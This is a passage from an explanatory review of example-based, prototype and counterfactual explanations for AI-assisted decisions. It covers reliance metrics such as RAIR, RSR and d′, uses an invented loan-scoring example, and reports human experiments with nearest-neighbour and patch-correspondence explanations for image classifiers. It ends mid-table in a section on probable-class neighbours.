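# Example-based, prototype and counterfactual explanations for people deciding with AI advice

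## What are these explanations, and how is their help to a decision-maker measured?

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the branch of AI research that develops ways to show people why a model produced a particular output. Much of it is meant for settings, now common in medicine, lending and hiring, where a model gives a prediction or recommendation (the AI advice) and a person weighs it and makes the final decision. Some of this advice is wrong, and a bare "refuse" or "malignant" gives the person little basis for judging whether it is. Researchers hoped that people who could see the reasons for a piece of advice might notice when those reasons were bad.

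Most of the explanations that researchers have tested on people are feature attributions, which score or highlight the parts of the input that counted most towards the model's answer. Example-based explanations instead show similar cases, typical cases, or the training cases that shaped the answer. Counterfactual explanations, which some researchers group with the example-based kind, describe a change to the input that would have altered the answer. Finding out whether any of these helps people decide better takes experiments with people, which are rarer than the number of methods would suggest. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI*, reviewed 97 papers with human evaluations and noted that only about a fifth of projects that evaluate explanations involve human subjects.

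### One refusal, explained several ways

Suppose a bank uses a model to advise its loan officers. The bank trained the model on past loans, and it knows whether each borrower repaid. The model turns five features of an application into a score. An average applicant earns €40,000 a year, spends 30% of it on debt payments, has been in the same job for five years, missed one payment in the last two years and asks for €12,000. That applicant scores 60. The score rises by one point for each extra €1,000 of income and by two for each extra year in the job. It falls by one point for each extra percentage point of income spent on debt, by eight for each extra missed payment and by one for each extra €1,000 requested. The advice is to approve at 50 or above and to refuse below 50. The example is invented, and real credit models are seldom so simple.

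The current applicant scores 36, so the advice is to refuse. The table shows her application beside the cases an officer might see as explanations.

| Case | Income | Debt payments (share of income) | Years in job | Missed payments | Loan | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present applicant | €36,000 | 42% | 4 | 2 | €10,000 | 36 | Advice: refuse |
| Nearest neighbour | €34,000 | 44% | 4 | 2 | €11,000 | 31 | Defaulted |
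| Prototype of the defaulters | €28,000 | 48% | 2 | 3 | €14,000 | 6 | Defaulted |
| Influential training case | €75,000 | 45% | 12 | 0 | €20,000 | 94 | Defaulted |
| Counterfactual | €36,000 | 28% | 4 | 2 | €10,000 | 50 | Advice would be: approve |

A feature attribution needs only the applicant's own row. Compared with the average applicant, she loses 12 points for her debt payments, 8 for her missed payments, 4 for her income and 2 for her short time in the job, and gains 2 for the modest loan. These scores are exact because the model is so simple. For complex models, methods such as LIME and SHAP fit a simpler stand-in model to the inputs and outputs and take the scores from that, while others, such as Grad-CAM, compute them from the model's internals (Casolin, Salim and Newell, 2024, *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance*). These after-the-fact explanations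 approximate the model and lose some information about it.

The nearest neighbour is the stored case closest to the present one under a chosen distance, here a borrower with almost the same file who defaulted. Interfaces often show several neighbours, with the model's prediction and the true outcome for each. Chen, Liao and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, point out that this helps people see how a model might make mistakes as well as how it decides. If most of the applicant's neighbours had repaid, for example, the officer would have a reason to doubt the refusal. Designers can also choose between normative examples, which come from the class that the advice names (here, defaulters), and comparative examples, which come from a rival class that looks similar, such as borrowers with much the same file who repaid.

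A prototype is a case, or part of a case, that the designer or the model has chosen to represent a class. The prototype defaulter earns less than the applicant, owes more and has missed more payments. It gives the officer an idea of what the model treats as a typical bad risk, but she has to judge how well the applicant fits.

An influential training case is one whose removal would change the model's answer most. It need not resemble the applicant. The one in the table is a prosperous borrower with a clean record who defaulted, and his only visible weakness was heavy debt. Suppose the bank deleted his case and retrained the model, and each percentage point of debt payments then lowered the score by 0.9 points instead of 1. The applicant's score would rise from 36 to about 37. Retraining a large model once for every stored case would be far too slow, so researchers use a formula to estimate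 the effect of removing each one.

A counterfactual explanation gives a change to the input that would have changed the answer. For example, if the applicant had spent 28% of her income on debt payments instead of 42%, the advice would have been to approve. Another true counterfactual is that she would have scored 52 if she had missed no payments. Any refusal has many counterfactuals, so the software has to search for some and choose among them. A causal explanation instead gives the feature values that led to the refusal, for instance that her debt payments came to 42% of her income and she had missed two payments. It doesn't show how much lower her debt payments would have had to be for approval.

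### What makes one case similar to another

"Similar" has no meaning until someone has chosen how to measure distance. The simplest measure adds up the differences between two cases, feature by feature. Suppose another past borrower, who repaid, was identical to the applicant except that he spent only 22% of his income on debt payments. In raw units he differs from her by 20, all in percentage points. The neighbour in the table, who defaulted, differs by €2,000 of income, €1,000 of loan and 2 percentage points, which adds up to 3,002. The borrower who repaid therefore counts as much nearer, but only because of the units in which the features are recorded. If the designer first divides each difference by the typical spread of its feature, say €10,000 for income, 10 points for debt payments and €5,000 for loans, the distances become 0.6 for the borrower who defaulted and 2.0 for the one who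 repaid. The applicant's refusal would then be shown with a default as the similar case, instead of a repaid loan.

Images and texts have no ready-made columns to compare. Two photographs of one bird, taken a moment apart, may differ in nearly every pixel. Designers therefore usually compare embeddings. A neural network processes its input in layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another, and the list at a late layer, often several hundred or a few thousand numbers long, is the case's embedding. Training pushes inputs that call for the same answer towards similar lists. The straight-line (Euclidean) distance between two lists x and y is then

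d(x, y) = √[(x₁ − y₁)² + (x₂ − y₂)² + …]

If embeddings had only three numbers, a photograph at (0.9, 0.1, 0.3) would be 0.14 from one at (0.8, 0.2, 0.3) and 1.14 from one at (0.1, 0.9, 0.4), so the software would return the one at (0.8, 0.2, 0.3) as the nearer neighbour.

Distance in an embedding measures similarity as the model represents it, which may differ from similarity as a person sees it. Two birds that look alike to a novice can be far apart if the model has learned to separate their species, and two unrelated pictures can be close together because both have water in the background. If the embedding comes from the model that gives the advice, the neighbours provide some information about that model. Neighbours from a separate model's embedding are only cases that resemble the present one by some other standard.

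### How the experiments work

In the simplest design, the participant sees the case, the advice and the explanation at once and gives one answer. This is quick and resembles much everyday software, but it does not show what the participant would have answered alone. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) also objects that people who see advice next to the question have less reason to engage with it, which can make the measured acceptance of wrong advice artificially high.

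The alternative is the judge-advisor design, which comes from older psychological research on human advice. The participant, or judge, answers alone, sees the advice, with or without an explanation, and then gives a final answer. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, for example, participants answered law-school admission questions and numerical estimation problems, received advice from the language model GPT-4o, and answered again, with bonus pay at stake both times. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments that measured reliance by behaviour. Twenty used this kind of sequence and four showed the advice at once (some did both). However, people who have already committed to an answer may think harder about the case, or defend their answer more stubbornly, than people who see the advice straight away, so the results may not carry over to software that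 shows its advice first.

In a different kind of test, participants predict the model's output. The loan officer would study some explained decisions and then, for a new applicant, guess whether the advice will be to approve or refuse. Researchers call this forward simulation, and Rong and colleagues class it as an objective measure of understanding, unlike people's ratings of their own understanding. In their survey, explanations improved these ratings but had mixed effects on measured understanding. People who predict the model's output well may still make poor decisions. An officer could learn to predict every refusal and still not know which ones are mistaken, because that also requires knowing something about borrowers.

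Most experiments also collect opinions. Of the 22 in Raees and Papangelis, 20 recorded ratings such as trust, confidence or usefulness. These ratings are worth having, but they measure attitudes rather than behaviour. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) treats trust as an attitude and reliance as a behaviour, and notes that a customer may distrust a bank's adviser and still decide that following the advice is the best option.

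### Counting good and bad reliance

Overreliance is accepting wrong AI advice, and underreliance is rejecting correct AI advice. Under the strict definition of appropriate reliance in *AI reliance and decision quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2025), a person should follow AI recommendations if and only if they are correct.

Complementary performance means that a person and an AI together are more accurate than either alone. If the officer gets 70% of cases right alone and the model 80%, the two together must beat 80%. This standard is hard to meet. Across 106 experiments in a meta-analysis cited by Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, combinations of people and AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone. Schemmer and colleagues reserve the term "appropriate reliance" for cases where the pair reaches this standard. They add that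 if a model's errors are random, nobody can tell its good advice from its bad, and the best policy is to follow either the person or the model, whichever is more accurate on average. An explanation can help a person tell good advice from bad only where the errors follow a pattern that the person has a chance of recognising.

To see who changed their mind and with what result, Schemmer and colleagues use the first answer in the judge-advisor design. They leave out every case in which the first answer and the advice coincide, because there nobody can tell reliance on the AI from reliance on oneself, and *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) rests on the same rule. Among the remaining cases they compute two shares:

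RAIR (relative AI reliance) = cases where the person was first wrong, the AI right, and the final answer right ÷ all cases where the person was first wrong and the AI right

RSR (relative self-reliance) = cases where the person was first right, the AI wrong, and the final answer right ÷ all cases where the person was first right and the AI wrong

Both measures run from 0 to 1, and a perfect decision-maker would score 1 on each. Here are twelve invented loan decisions with a judge-advisor record. To make the conditions comparable, the first answers are the same under plain advice, explanation A and explanation B.

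| Case | First answer | AI advice | Final answer, plain advice | Final answer, explanation A | Final answer, explanation B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | wrong | right | right | right | right |
| 2 | wrong | right | wrong | right | right |
| 3 | wrong | right | wrong | right | right |
| 4 | wrong | right | wrong | wrong | wrong |
| 5 | right | wrong | right | right | right |
| 6 | right | wrong | right | wrong | right |
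| 7 | right | wrong | right | wrong | right |
| 8 | right | wrong | wrong | wrong | wrong |
| 9 | right | right | right | right | right |
| 10 | right | right | right | right | right |
| 11 | right | right | right | right | right |
| 12 | wrong | wrong | wrong | wrong | wrong |

The officer alone is right in seven of the twelve cases, and so is the model. RAIR is calculated over cases 1 to 4 and RSR over cases 5 to 8. With plain advice, RAIR is 1/4 and RSR is 3/4. Explanation A raises RAIR to 3/4, which would look like a success on its own, but it also lowers RSR to 1/4, and the officer still gets seven cases right.

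With plain advice, she switches to the AI's answer in one of the four cases where the AI is right and one of the four where it is wrong. With explanation A, she switches in three of the four cases in both groups, so she follows the AI three times as often but no more selectively. With explanation B, RAIR is 3/4, up from 1/4 with plain advice, while RSR stays at 3/4. She gets nine of the twelve cases right, more than she or the model does alone.

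Signal detection theory, a method from psychology for separating a person's ability to tell two things apart from a general leaning towards one response, puts numbers on this difference. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) applies it to advice-taking. Let H be the share of right advice that a person accepts and F the share of wrong advice that she accepts, and let z convert a share into its position on the standard normal curve. Then

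d′ = z(H) − z(F)  and  c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

where d′ measures discrimination and c measures the leaning, with negative values for a person who tends to accept. In the eight disagreements of the table, H equals RAIR and F equals 1 − RSR. Plain advice gives d′ = 0 and c = +0.67, and explanation A gives d′ = 0 and c = −0.67, so all that moved was the leaning. With explanation B, d′ is 1.35 and c is 0. Real data are rarely so tidy. If RAIR rises by much more than RSR falls, there may be some better discrimination mixed in with the extra following, and d′ is then a better guide than either share by itself.

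Following the AI more often can raise a person's accuracy even if she has learned nothing about which advice to doubt. If the AI had been right in six of the eight disagreements, an officer who switched to its answer a quarter of the time, regardless of whether it was right, would get three of the eight right on average. One who switched three quarters of the time would get five. In the model in *Beyond AI advice*, a tendency to accept advice helps when the AI is more accurate than the person and can do harm when the person is more accurate.

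Mishra and colleagues asked 240 participants to judge used-car prices with advice from a model that combined photographs and specifications. They arranged the cases so that the advice was right 75% of the time whether or not the two sources agreed. Participants who could see that the sources agreed accepted the advice more often, even though agreement did not make it more likely to be right.

The experiment that Schemmer and colleagues used to introduce RAIR and RSR shows how hard these numbers are to interpret. In 2023 they reported on 199 online participants who each judged whether 16 hotel reviews were genuine or fake. The model was 86% accurate overall, but the researchers chose the reviews so that it was right on exactly half. One group received only the model's advice, and the other also saw the words that most influenced its prediction, a feature attribution. RAIR was 29.6% with plain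 advice and 38.9% with the highlighted words, a difference at the edge of statistical significance (p = 0.05). RSR was 71.9% and 69.5%, which the researchers did not consider a significant change (p = 0.54). They concluded that the highlights had not simply made people rely more on the advice, because that would have reduced RSR significantly.

That conclusion is stronger than the data support. With standard errors of about three points on each figure, RSR could have fallen by as much as the nine-point rise in RAIR. Participants given plain advice had a high RSR, but they hardly distinguished right advice from wrong. They switched about 30% of the time when right advice contradicted them and about 28% of the time when wrong advice did. Neither group reached complementary performance.

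Researchers also use cruder measures. The switch fraction is how often people drop their first answer for the AI's, and the weight of advice is how far they move a numerical estimate towards the AI's. For example, someone who guesses 100, is told 200 and settles on 150 has a weight of 0.5. Neither measure takes into account whether the change improved the answer. Researchers also calculate overreliance in different ways. In the plain-advice column of the table, the officer ends with the AI's wrong answer in two of the five cases where the AI was wrong, a rate of 40%. *A Survey of AI Reliance* (Eckhardt, Kühl and colleagues, 2024) defines overreliance this way, as following incorrect advice. In one of those two cases, number 12, the officer was wrong before she saw any advice. Excluding it gives a rate of one in four. Raees and Papangelis divide by all the initial disagreements, which gives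 one in eight. Two papers that report different rates of overreliance may therefore have observed much the same behaviour.

### Why plain advice has to be one of the comparisons

Final accuracy is the most common outcome measured in these experiments (16 of the 22 in Raees and Papangelis), but Raees and Papangelis warn that it does not directly show whether reliance was appropriate. The size of any gain in accuracy also depends on the comparison. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes studies that compare the joint result only with the result of the person working alone. Suppose officers get 60% right alone, 72% with plain advice and 72% with advice and an explanation. Compared with officers working alone, the explanation seems to add 12 points, but all 12 came from the prediction. A comparison with no AI shows whether the whole system is worth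 having, but measuring what the explanation adds requires a comparison with plain advice. Mishra and colleagues cite a second meta-analysis in which AI assistance improved performance but explanations brought no further gain over predictions alone.

A group that receives advice without explanations can also reveal when an explanation does harm. In the pilot study reported in *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022), participants followed 62.0% of the wrong recommendations when they saw no explanation, 62.5% with feature-based explanations and 70.9% when the explanation consisted of predicted outcomes. Without the no-explanation group, researchers could not have told that feature-based explanations left people's judgement roughly unchanged and that predicted outcomes probably made it worse.

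## Do similar images help people tell when an image classifier is wrong?

An image classifier assigns a picture to one of a fixed set of categories. Showing people a few similar pictures from the training data beside the classifier's label seems like an easy way to let them check it, since anyone can compare two photographs. Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021) tested this idea on 320 lay participants and 11 machine-learning researchers in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*.

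Their classifier was ResNet-34, a standard neural network at the time. It correctly labels about 73% of the test pictures in ImageNet, a collection of about 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 categories. Of the lay participants, 161 judged ImageNet pictures and 159 judged pictures from Stanford Dogs, which covers the 120 dog breeds in ImageNet. Each participant saw a picture with the model's label and confidence score, and answered yes or no to whether the label was correct. Participants did not give an initial answer before seeing the model's label, so RAIR and RSR cannot be calculated from the data.

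One group got only the label and the confidence score. Three groups also got a heatmap, which came from Grad-CAM, from Extremal Perturbation (which searches for the small set of pixels that best supports the label), or from a separate program that marks the most conspicuous object without using the classifier. The last group saw the three training pictures from the predicted class that were nearest to the picture being judged, measured in a late layer's embedding. Each group had 30 to 35 people, and each person judged 30 pictures.

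For each dataset the researchers used 450 pictures. The model had labelled 150 correctly and 150 wrongly. The other 150 were adversarial, meaning the researchers had made barely visible changes to the pixels that caused the model to mislabel them. The table gives the percentage of correct judgements.

| Shown with the label | ImageNet, label right | ImageNet, label wrong | ImageNet, all (with altered pictures) | Dogs, label right | Dogs, label wrong | Dogs, all (with altered pictures) |
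|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence score only | 85.6 | 60.8 | 72.4 | 75.1 | 41.7 | 61.7 |
| Grad-CAM heatmap | 89.1 | 59.4 | 72.6 | 77.9 | 39.5 | 60.6 |
| Extremal Perturbation heatmap | 86.7 | 60.3 | 73.9 | 79.0 | 32.5 | 56.7 |
| Conspicuous-object heatmap | 83.8 | 60.4 | 72.1 | 71.2 | 46.2 | 61.7 |
| Three nearest neighbours | 89.3 | 63.3 | 76.1 | 79.6 | 33.0 | 57.2 |

On ImageNet, participants shown neighbours did best. Their lead over the Grad-CAM and conspicuous-object groups was statistically significant, but Nguyen and colleagues report no significant lead over the group shown only the confidence score. On dogs, participants shown neighbours did significantly worse than the confidence-only group. Every group did poorly on these pictures. The model was wrong on two thirds of them, so a participant who rejected its label every time would have scored about 67%.

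On the unaltered ImageNet pictures, d′ was 1.34 with the confidence score alone, 1.47 with Grad-CAM and 1.58 with neighbours, which suggests that neighbours made people somewhat better at telling right labels from wrong ones. On dogs, d′ fell from 0.47 with the score alone to 0.39 with neighbours. Participants who saw neighbours accepted more of the right dog labels (80% against 75%), but also more of the wrong ones (67% against 58%). On the altered pictures, neighbours also helped people reject false ImageNet labels (75.1% correct against about 71% with the score alone), while on dogs the people with only a confidence score caught the most errors.

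Neighbours look better in a second calculation. The experiment contained far more errors than the datasets do, so Nguyen and colleagues reweighted the answers on unaltered pictures to match the datasets' mix. Accuracy on dogs was then 82.9% with neighbours, higher than in any other group and higher than the 81.1% from a simple rule that accepts the label whenever the model's confidence is at least 50%. Neighbours did better because the model labels about 71% of the dog pictures correctly and with high confidence, and participants with neighbours accepted 97% of those labels, against 87% with the score alone.

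The comparison is also limited because even the confidence-only group saw examples. Before each question, every participant read a short definition of the label and saw three training pictures of that class, picked at random from those the model had labelled correctly and confidently. The experiment therefore measures what similar pictures add to randomly chosen ones.

The 11 researchers, all doctoral students or postdocs, repeated the ImageNet task. The six shown neighbours averaged 76.7% accuracy, and the five shown Grad-CAM averaged 68.0%. These groups are too small to support firm conclusions, and none of the researchers worked with the confidence score alone. The researchers shown neighbours were hardly more accurate than the lay participants shown neighbours (76.1%).

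### Why a neighbour exposes one error and hides another

In one ImageNet trial, the model labelled a bee eater as a lorikeet. The three nearest-neighbour images showed lorikeets, which have a blue and orange pattern that the bee eater lacks, so even someone who had heard of neither bird could see the mismatch. A chameleon labelled "walking stick" (the insect) and a grocery store labelled "horse cart" were as easy to reject. The heatmaps for such pictures mostly highlighted the main object, whether or not the label was right.

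When the model mislabels a dog, it usually names a breed that looks much like the right one, such as malamute for an Eskimo dog or Shetland sheepdog for a collie. The neighbours are then three dogs that a lay person can't tell from the one in question, so the resemblance seems to confirm the label. Because the search covered only the class that the model had named, the neighbours could contradict the label only by looking different. The loan officer's nearest neighbour might have repaid despite a prediction of default, but a dog labelled malamute is always shown with malamutes. Drawing neighbours from several likely classes would remove that limit.

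Nguyen and colleagues attribute the poor results on dogs partly to lay people's lack of knowledge about breeds, but their data support this only weakly. Before each trial, they asked participants whether they knew the category. When participants were shown neighbours, their accuracy on dogs was 56.4% for breeds they said they knew and 57.8% for the others. Knowing of a breed, such as the malamute, is apparently not enough to tell it from a similar one, such as the Eskimo dog.

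Neighbours also helped people accept correct labels that looked doubtful. In one picture, African hunting dogs were only partly visible and the model had little confidence in its label, but close-ups of the same species gave people a reason to accept it. Some apparent mistakes were due to problems with the official labels. About 63% of the medium-confidence ImageNet pictures that neighbour users got wrong had a debatable official label. In one case, the nearest neighbour was clearly the same picture as the query but had a different label.

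### Matching parts of pictures

*Visual correspondence-based explanations improve AI robustness and human-AI team accuracy* (Nguyen, Taesiri and Nguyen, 2022) opens with a picture of an ibex against clouds and blue sky. A classifier that labels a picture by a vote among the most similar stored pictures called the ibex a parachute, because photographs of parachutes have the same sky. The classifier's network, ResNet-50, turns a picture into a grid of 7 × 7 patches, each with a list of 2,048 numbers, then averages the 49 lists into one. If an animal fills four patches, the other 45 make up 92% of the average.

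The researchers, two of whom had run the 2021 study, built two classifiers that compare patches. Both begin in the same way. The software measures the distance between the averaged embedding of the query Q and that of every stored picture G,

D(Q, G) = 1 − (f(Q) · f(G)) ÷ (‖f(Q)‖ ‖f(G)‖)

which is 0 when the two lists point in the same direction and grows as they diverge. It keeps the 50 nearest pictures. The ordinary nearest-neighbour classifier, kNN, skips what follows and gives the label that is most common among the nearest 20.

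The first of the new classifiers, EMD-Corr, re-sorts the 50 pictures by the earth mover's distance, which is the least effort needed to turn one heap of earth into another. Each patch of the query gets a weight according to how well it matches the other picture as a whole, and so does each patch of the stored picture. An algorithm then looks for the cheapest way to move the weight from the query's patches to the stored picture's patches. It chooses flows f_ij from patch i to patch j that make

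Σ d_ij × f_ij

as small as possible, where d_ij is the distance between the two patches and the flows add up to 1. Of the 2,401 possible pairs it keeps the five with the largest flows, and the sum of d × f over those five is the new distance between the pictures. To take invented numbers, let each of the five flows be 0.05. A stored ibex whose horns and head lie 0.2 from the query's would score 5 × 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.05. A parachute whose best patches lie 0.6 away would score 0.15 and drop down the list.

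The second classifier, CHM-Corr, works in the reverse order. It first uses a separate network, trained to find corresponding points, to match each of the query's 49 patches with a patch in the stored picture. It then discards the query patches that matter little to the match and compares the remaining pairs. The five most similar pairs determine how close the two pictures are.

Both classifiers choose a label by a vote among the 20 best pictures after re-sorting. The user sees up to five of the pictures that carry the winning label, with boxes linking five matched patches in each to patches of the query. Because the matches determined the ranking, the boxes show part of how the classifier reached its answer, whereas the neighbours in the 2021 study came from a separate search run after ResNet-34 had answered. The new classifiers were a little less accurate than ResNet-50 on ordinary pictures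 (on birds, 85.0% for EMD-Corr and 83.3% for CHM-Corr, against 85.8%) and more accurate on unusual or tampered ones.

### What people did with the matched patches

The 2022 experiment used the same yes-or-no task with pictures from ImageNet and CUB, a set of photographs of 200 bird species. It had 709 online participants, about 60 for each method on each dataset, and each judged 30 pictures. The classifier was right on half of the pictures. On ImageNet, people who saw ResNet-50's label and confidence with no explanation did best, at 81.6%, followed by EMD-Corr at 78.9%, CHM-Corr at 77.2% and kNN at 75.8%. The correspondence boxes made no significant difference there.

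Neighbours helped on ImageNet in the 2021 study, so this looks like a reversal, but differences in how hard the errors were to spot may explain part of the gap. The 2021 study kept the classifier the same and varied the explanation, while in 2022 each group judged a different classifier's answers on different pictures. The kNN classifier also errs when similar pictures from the wrong class win the vote, and people then see those pictures as its explanation, so its mistakes nearly always come with persuasive evidence.

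The bird results below are percentages of correct judgements. The 96% for kNN, the 50% for EMD-Corr and the d′ values are derived from the published averages and acceptance rates.

| Classifier and explanation | Label right (people accepted) | Label wrong (people rejected) | Average | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, none | 90 | 41 | 65.5 | 1.05 |
| kNN, five neighbours | 96 | 33 | 64.8 | 1.35 |
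| EMD-Corr, neighbours with boxes | 85 | 50 | 67.6 | 1.04 |
| CHM-Corr, neighbours with boxes | 86 | 53 | 69.7 | 1.17 |

Nguyen, Taesiri and Nguyen emphasise how many errors users caught. CHM-Corr users rejected 53% of the wrong labels and kNN users only 33%, and both formats with boxes did significantly better than all the other methods. The boxes themselves seem to have made the difference, since participants who saw the same re-sorted pictures without boxes averaged 64.1% and 65.7%.

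The box formats look worse on d′ than on average accuracy. People with boxes rejected more labels of every kind, including correct ones, and were barely better at telling right labels from wrong ones than people with no explanation. Being more sceptical raised their average accuracy because half of the labels in the experiment were wrong. In ordinary use these classifiers are wrong on about one bird in six or seven. If people accepted and rejected at the same rates with that mix, kNN users would be right about 87% of the time, people with no explanation 83% and users of either box format 80%. Only the kNN users would then beat their own classifier, and by less than two points. People may behave differently when errors are rare, and a d′ that depends on a 96% acceptance rate is not very stable. Still, which bird explanation is best depends on how often the model errs and how much harm a missed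 error does.

The boxes may have made people more sceptical because re-sorting by patches brings up more varied pictures, which the researchers suggest give more grounds for doubt. In one case, both kNN and CHM-Corr labelled a phoebe (*Sayornis*) as an olive-sided flycatcher, and all four kNN users accepted the label while all three CHM-Corr users rejected it. Some boxes also landed on background, and the researchers suggest that people who saw such matches may simply have lost faith in the classifier. The 2021 table fits this second explanation, since the heatmap that had nothing to do with the classifier led people to catch more wrong dog labels than any real explanation did. Both effects may have contributed, and the experiment cannot separate them.

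Look-alike species were hard to tell apart whatever people were shown. The appendix to *Visual correspondence-based explanations improve AI robustness and human-AI team accuracy* lists the bird pairs that misled the most users. A California gull labelled as a western gull is near the top for kNN and for both box formats. Similar images can also mislead people about familiar objects. ResNet-50 and EMD-Corr both labelled a tow truck as a cab. Everyone who saw no explanation rejected the label, but three of the six people who saw EMD-Corr's neighbours, with or without boxes, accepted it.

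The researchers also estimated what would happen if the classifier decided alone whenever its confidence passed a threshold and people judged the rest:

team accuracy = share decided by the classifier × its accuracy there + remaining share × people's accuracy there

These results come from existing answers, not a new experiment. The baseline was the classifier accepting or rejecting its own labels by a confidence threshold. On ImageNet, dividing the work between people and the classifier raised average accuracy across the four classifiers from 85.8% to 87.9%, which is complementary performance. The highest accuracy, 88.6%, was for ResNet-50 without any explanation, so the gain came from dividing the work, not from the pictures. On birds, average accuracy went from 86.78% to 86.80%. CHM-Corr gained the most there, from 85.5% to 86.3%, but was still less accurate than ResNet-50 on its own (87.4%).

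### Guessing what the classifier will answer

Neighbours may instead be useful for teaching people how a classifier behaves. *Won't You See My Neighbor?* (Glasgow, Kopecky and colleagues, 2022) reports a forward-simulation experiment with 149 online participants. The classifier sorted photographs into baseball and not baseball, the latter mostly other sports. For each of 60 pictures, in three blocks of 20, participants said whether the picture was about baseball, predicted what the classifier would say, and then learned its answer. In the second and third blocks, one group also saw the picture's four closest neighbours on a two-dimensional map that the researchers had made from the classifier's features. These neighbours often came from the other class.

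In the first block both groups predicted about 12 of the 20 answers correctly. In the last block the group with neighbours reached 14.3 and the group without them 12.8, a highly significant difference. Even 14.3 is a modest score, since the classifier was right on 14 of the 20 pictures in each block and anyone who assumed it was always right would have scored 14. People did better when more of the neighbours belonged to the class the classifier then named, so they seem to have used the most common class among the neighbours as a rough guide to its answer.

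Seeing neighbours unexpectedly made participants worse at recognising baseball. Those without neighbours recognised it correctly in about 98% of the pictures throughout, while those with neighbours fell from 98.9% in the first block to 92.4% and 93.4% in the next two. A picture of a soccer pitch surrounded by baseball fields apparently began to look like baseball to them as well. Glasgow and colleagues did not show the classifier's answer until after people had judged, so the drop can't come from deferring to its advice. Neighbours can therefore change how a person sees the case itself, and a loan officer or radiologist whose view shifts in this way is a weaker check on the model.

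### Examples that make errors look reasonable

Experiments with handwritten digits found something similar in people's ratings. *Play MNIST For Me!* (2020), an earlier report of this work, describes two experiments in which 349 people judged a digit classifier's answers, with or without similar digits from its training data. People who saw the examples rated the classifier's mistakes as more correct than people who did not. Separately, once errors made up more than 4% of the answers, people trusted the classifier less and rated it as less reasonable.

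Kenny, Ford and colleagues (2021) published the fuller set of studies in *Explaining black-box classifiers using post-hoc explanations-by-example* and reported that examples affected only how people perceived errors. Their method, which they call a twin system, pairs the neural network with a nearest-neighbour search that uses the network's own feature weights, so the examples reflect the features that mattered to its answer. For instance, a sloppy 9 that the network reads as a 4 appears beside several 4s with nearly closed tops, which makes the mistake understandable.

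This helps someone who wants to know why a classifier fails, but it may make someone who has to catch the failure more inclined to let it through. The participants rated answers and made no decisions that depended on them, so the ratings do not show that anyone would have relied on the wrong digits. Digits are also an unusually safe test because every participant can read them without help.

*Explaining Classifications to Non Experts* (2022) moved the test to Kannada, a script of southern India that the participants could not read. It notes that there was no earlier evidence on how people respond to examples from an unfamiliar set of images. *Feature-Guided Neighbor Selection for Non-Expert Evaluation of Model Predictions* (Ford and Keane, 2025) reports that non-experts had difficulty using the explanations for Kannada, particularly when the classifier was wrong, and tries a different way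 of choosing examples.

In one study, 98 online participants judged 36 classifications of Kannada digits, half of them wrong. One group saw three ordinary nearest neighbours from the class the classifier had named. The other saw three images from the same class that were closest to its typical form in the regions that mattered most for recognising it. These typical images were farther from the query than ordinary neighbours. On a five-point scale of correctness, participants who saw the typical images rated wrong classifications 2.49 on average, against 2.83 for those who saw ordinary neighbours. Their ratings of right classifications were almost the same (4.33 and 4.35). The two groups also differed significantly in their judgements of whether the classifier was right.

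The result fits the account of dogs and gulls. The nearest images from the wrong class make the error hardest to see, while more typical ones make the mismatch visible. But Ford and Keane had no group without examples, so their experiment can't show whether typical images are better than none.

### Newer vision models

As of October 2026, no published study appears to have repeated the 2021 or 2022 experiment with a newer vision model. The nearest follow-up from 2025, by Ford and Keane, used a small network and six kinds of digit. Bird experiments continue, and some compare explanation formats. In *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (2026), participants study three examples each of Le Conte's sparrows and Savannah sparrows, then sort ten photographs into the two species. That work concerns models that predict named features, such as wing colour, and derive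 the species from them, which is a different kind of explanation from similar images.

The gap matters because the errors have probably changed. ResNet-34 made many mistakes like the bee-eater one, which three pictures of lorikeets are enough to expose. A more accurate classifier should make fewer of those, and a larger share of its errors is likely to be confusions between classes that look alike, where similar images have helped people least.

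## Which similar cases should people be shown, and in what form?

In the online game QuickDraw, people sketch an object and a neural network tries to recognise it. Cai, Jongejan and Holbrook (2019), in *The Effects of Example-Based Explanations in a Machine Learning Interface*, tested two kinds of example on 1,150 players, both drawn from the network's training data. Normative examples were drawings of the object the player had meant to draw, and comparative examples were drawings from similar-looking classes. If the network failed to recognise a player's avocado, for instance, the normative examples would be other people's avocados and the comparative ones might be pears.

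When the network failed, players who saw normative examples felt they understood the system better and rated its ability higher. Comparative examples did not always improve players' opinions. Cai, Jongejan and Holbrook suggest that these examples sometimes exposed the network's limitations and may have surprised people.

Later researchers have treated this suggestion as a result. *Comparables XAI* (Zhang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) cites the experiment as finding that comparative examples reveal an AI's limitations better than normative ones do. A common, stronger claim is that examples from rival classes help people tell right advice from wrong, while examples from the predicted class merely persuade them to accept it.

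The drawing game could not test that idea. Players knew what they had drawn, so they always knew whether the network was right, and they had no advice to accept or reject. The normative examples also came from the class the player intended, which after a failure is not the class the network named. Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen, by contrast, took their 2021 neighbours only from the named class.

### One neighbour from each likely class

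In *PCNN* (short for probable-class nearest neighbours), Nguyen, Chen and colleagues (2023) tried to avoid the look-alike problem. If a classifier wrongly labels a tern as a Caspian tern, the user sees one Caspian tern and the nearest picture from each of the four species the classifier ranks next most likely, instead of five Caspian terns.

The same pictures can also correct the classifier. From each of the classifier's ten likeliest classes, the software takes the training picture nearest to the query in the classifier's embedding. A second network, the comparator, then examines the query beside each of these pictures and gives a score from 0 to 1 for whether the two show the same class. The software multiplies this score by the classifier's own probability and picks the class with the highest product. In one case from *PCNN*, the picture showed a lazuli bunting (the products are worked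 out from the published scores):

| Class | Classifier's probability | Comparator's score | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indigo bunting | 57% | 0.00 | 0.00 |
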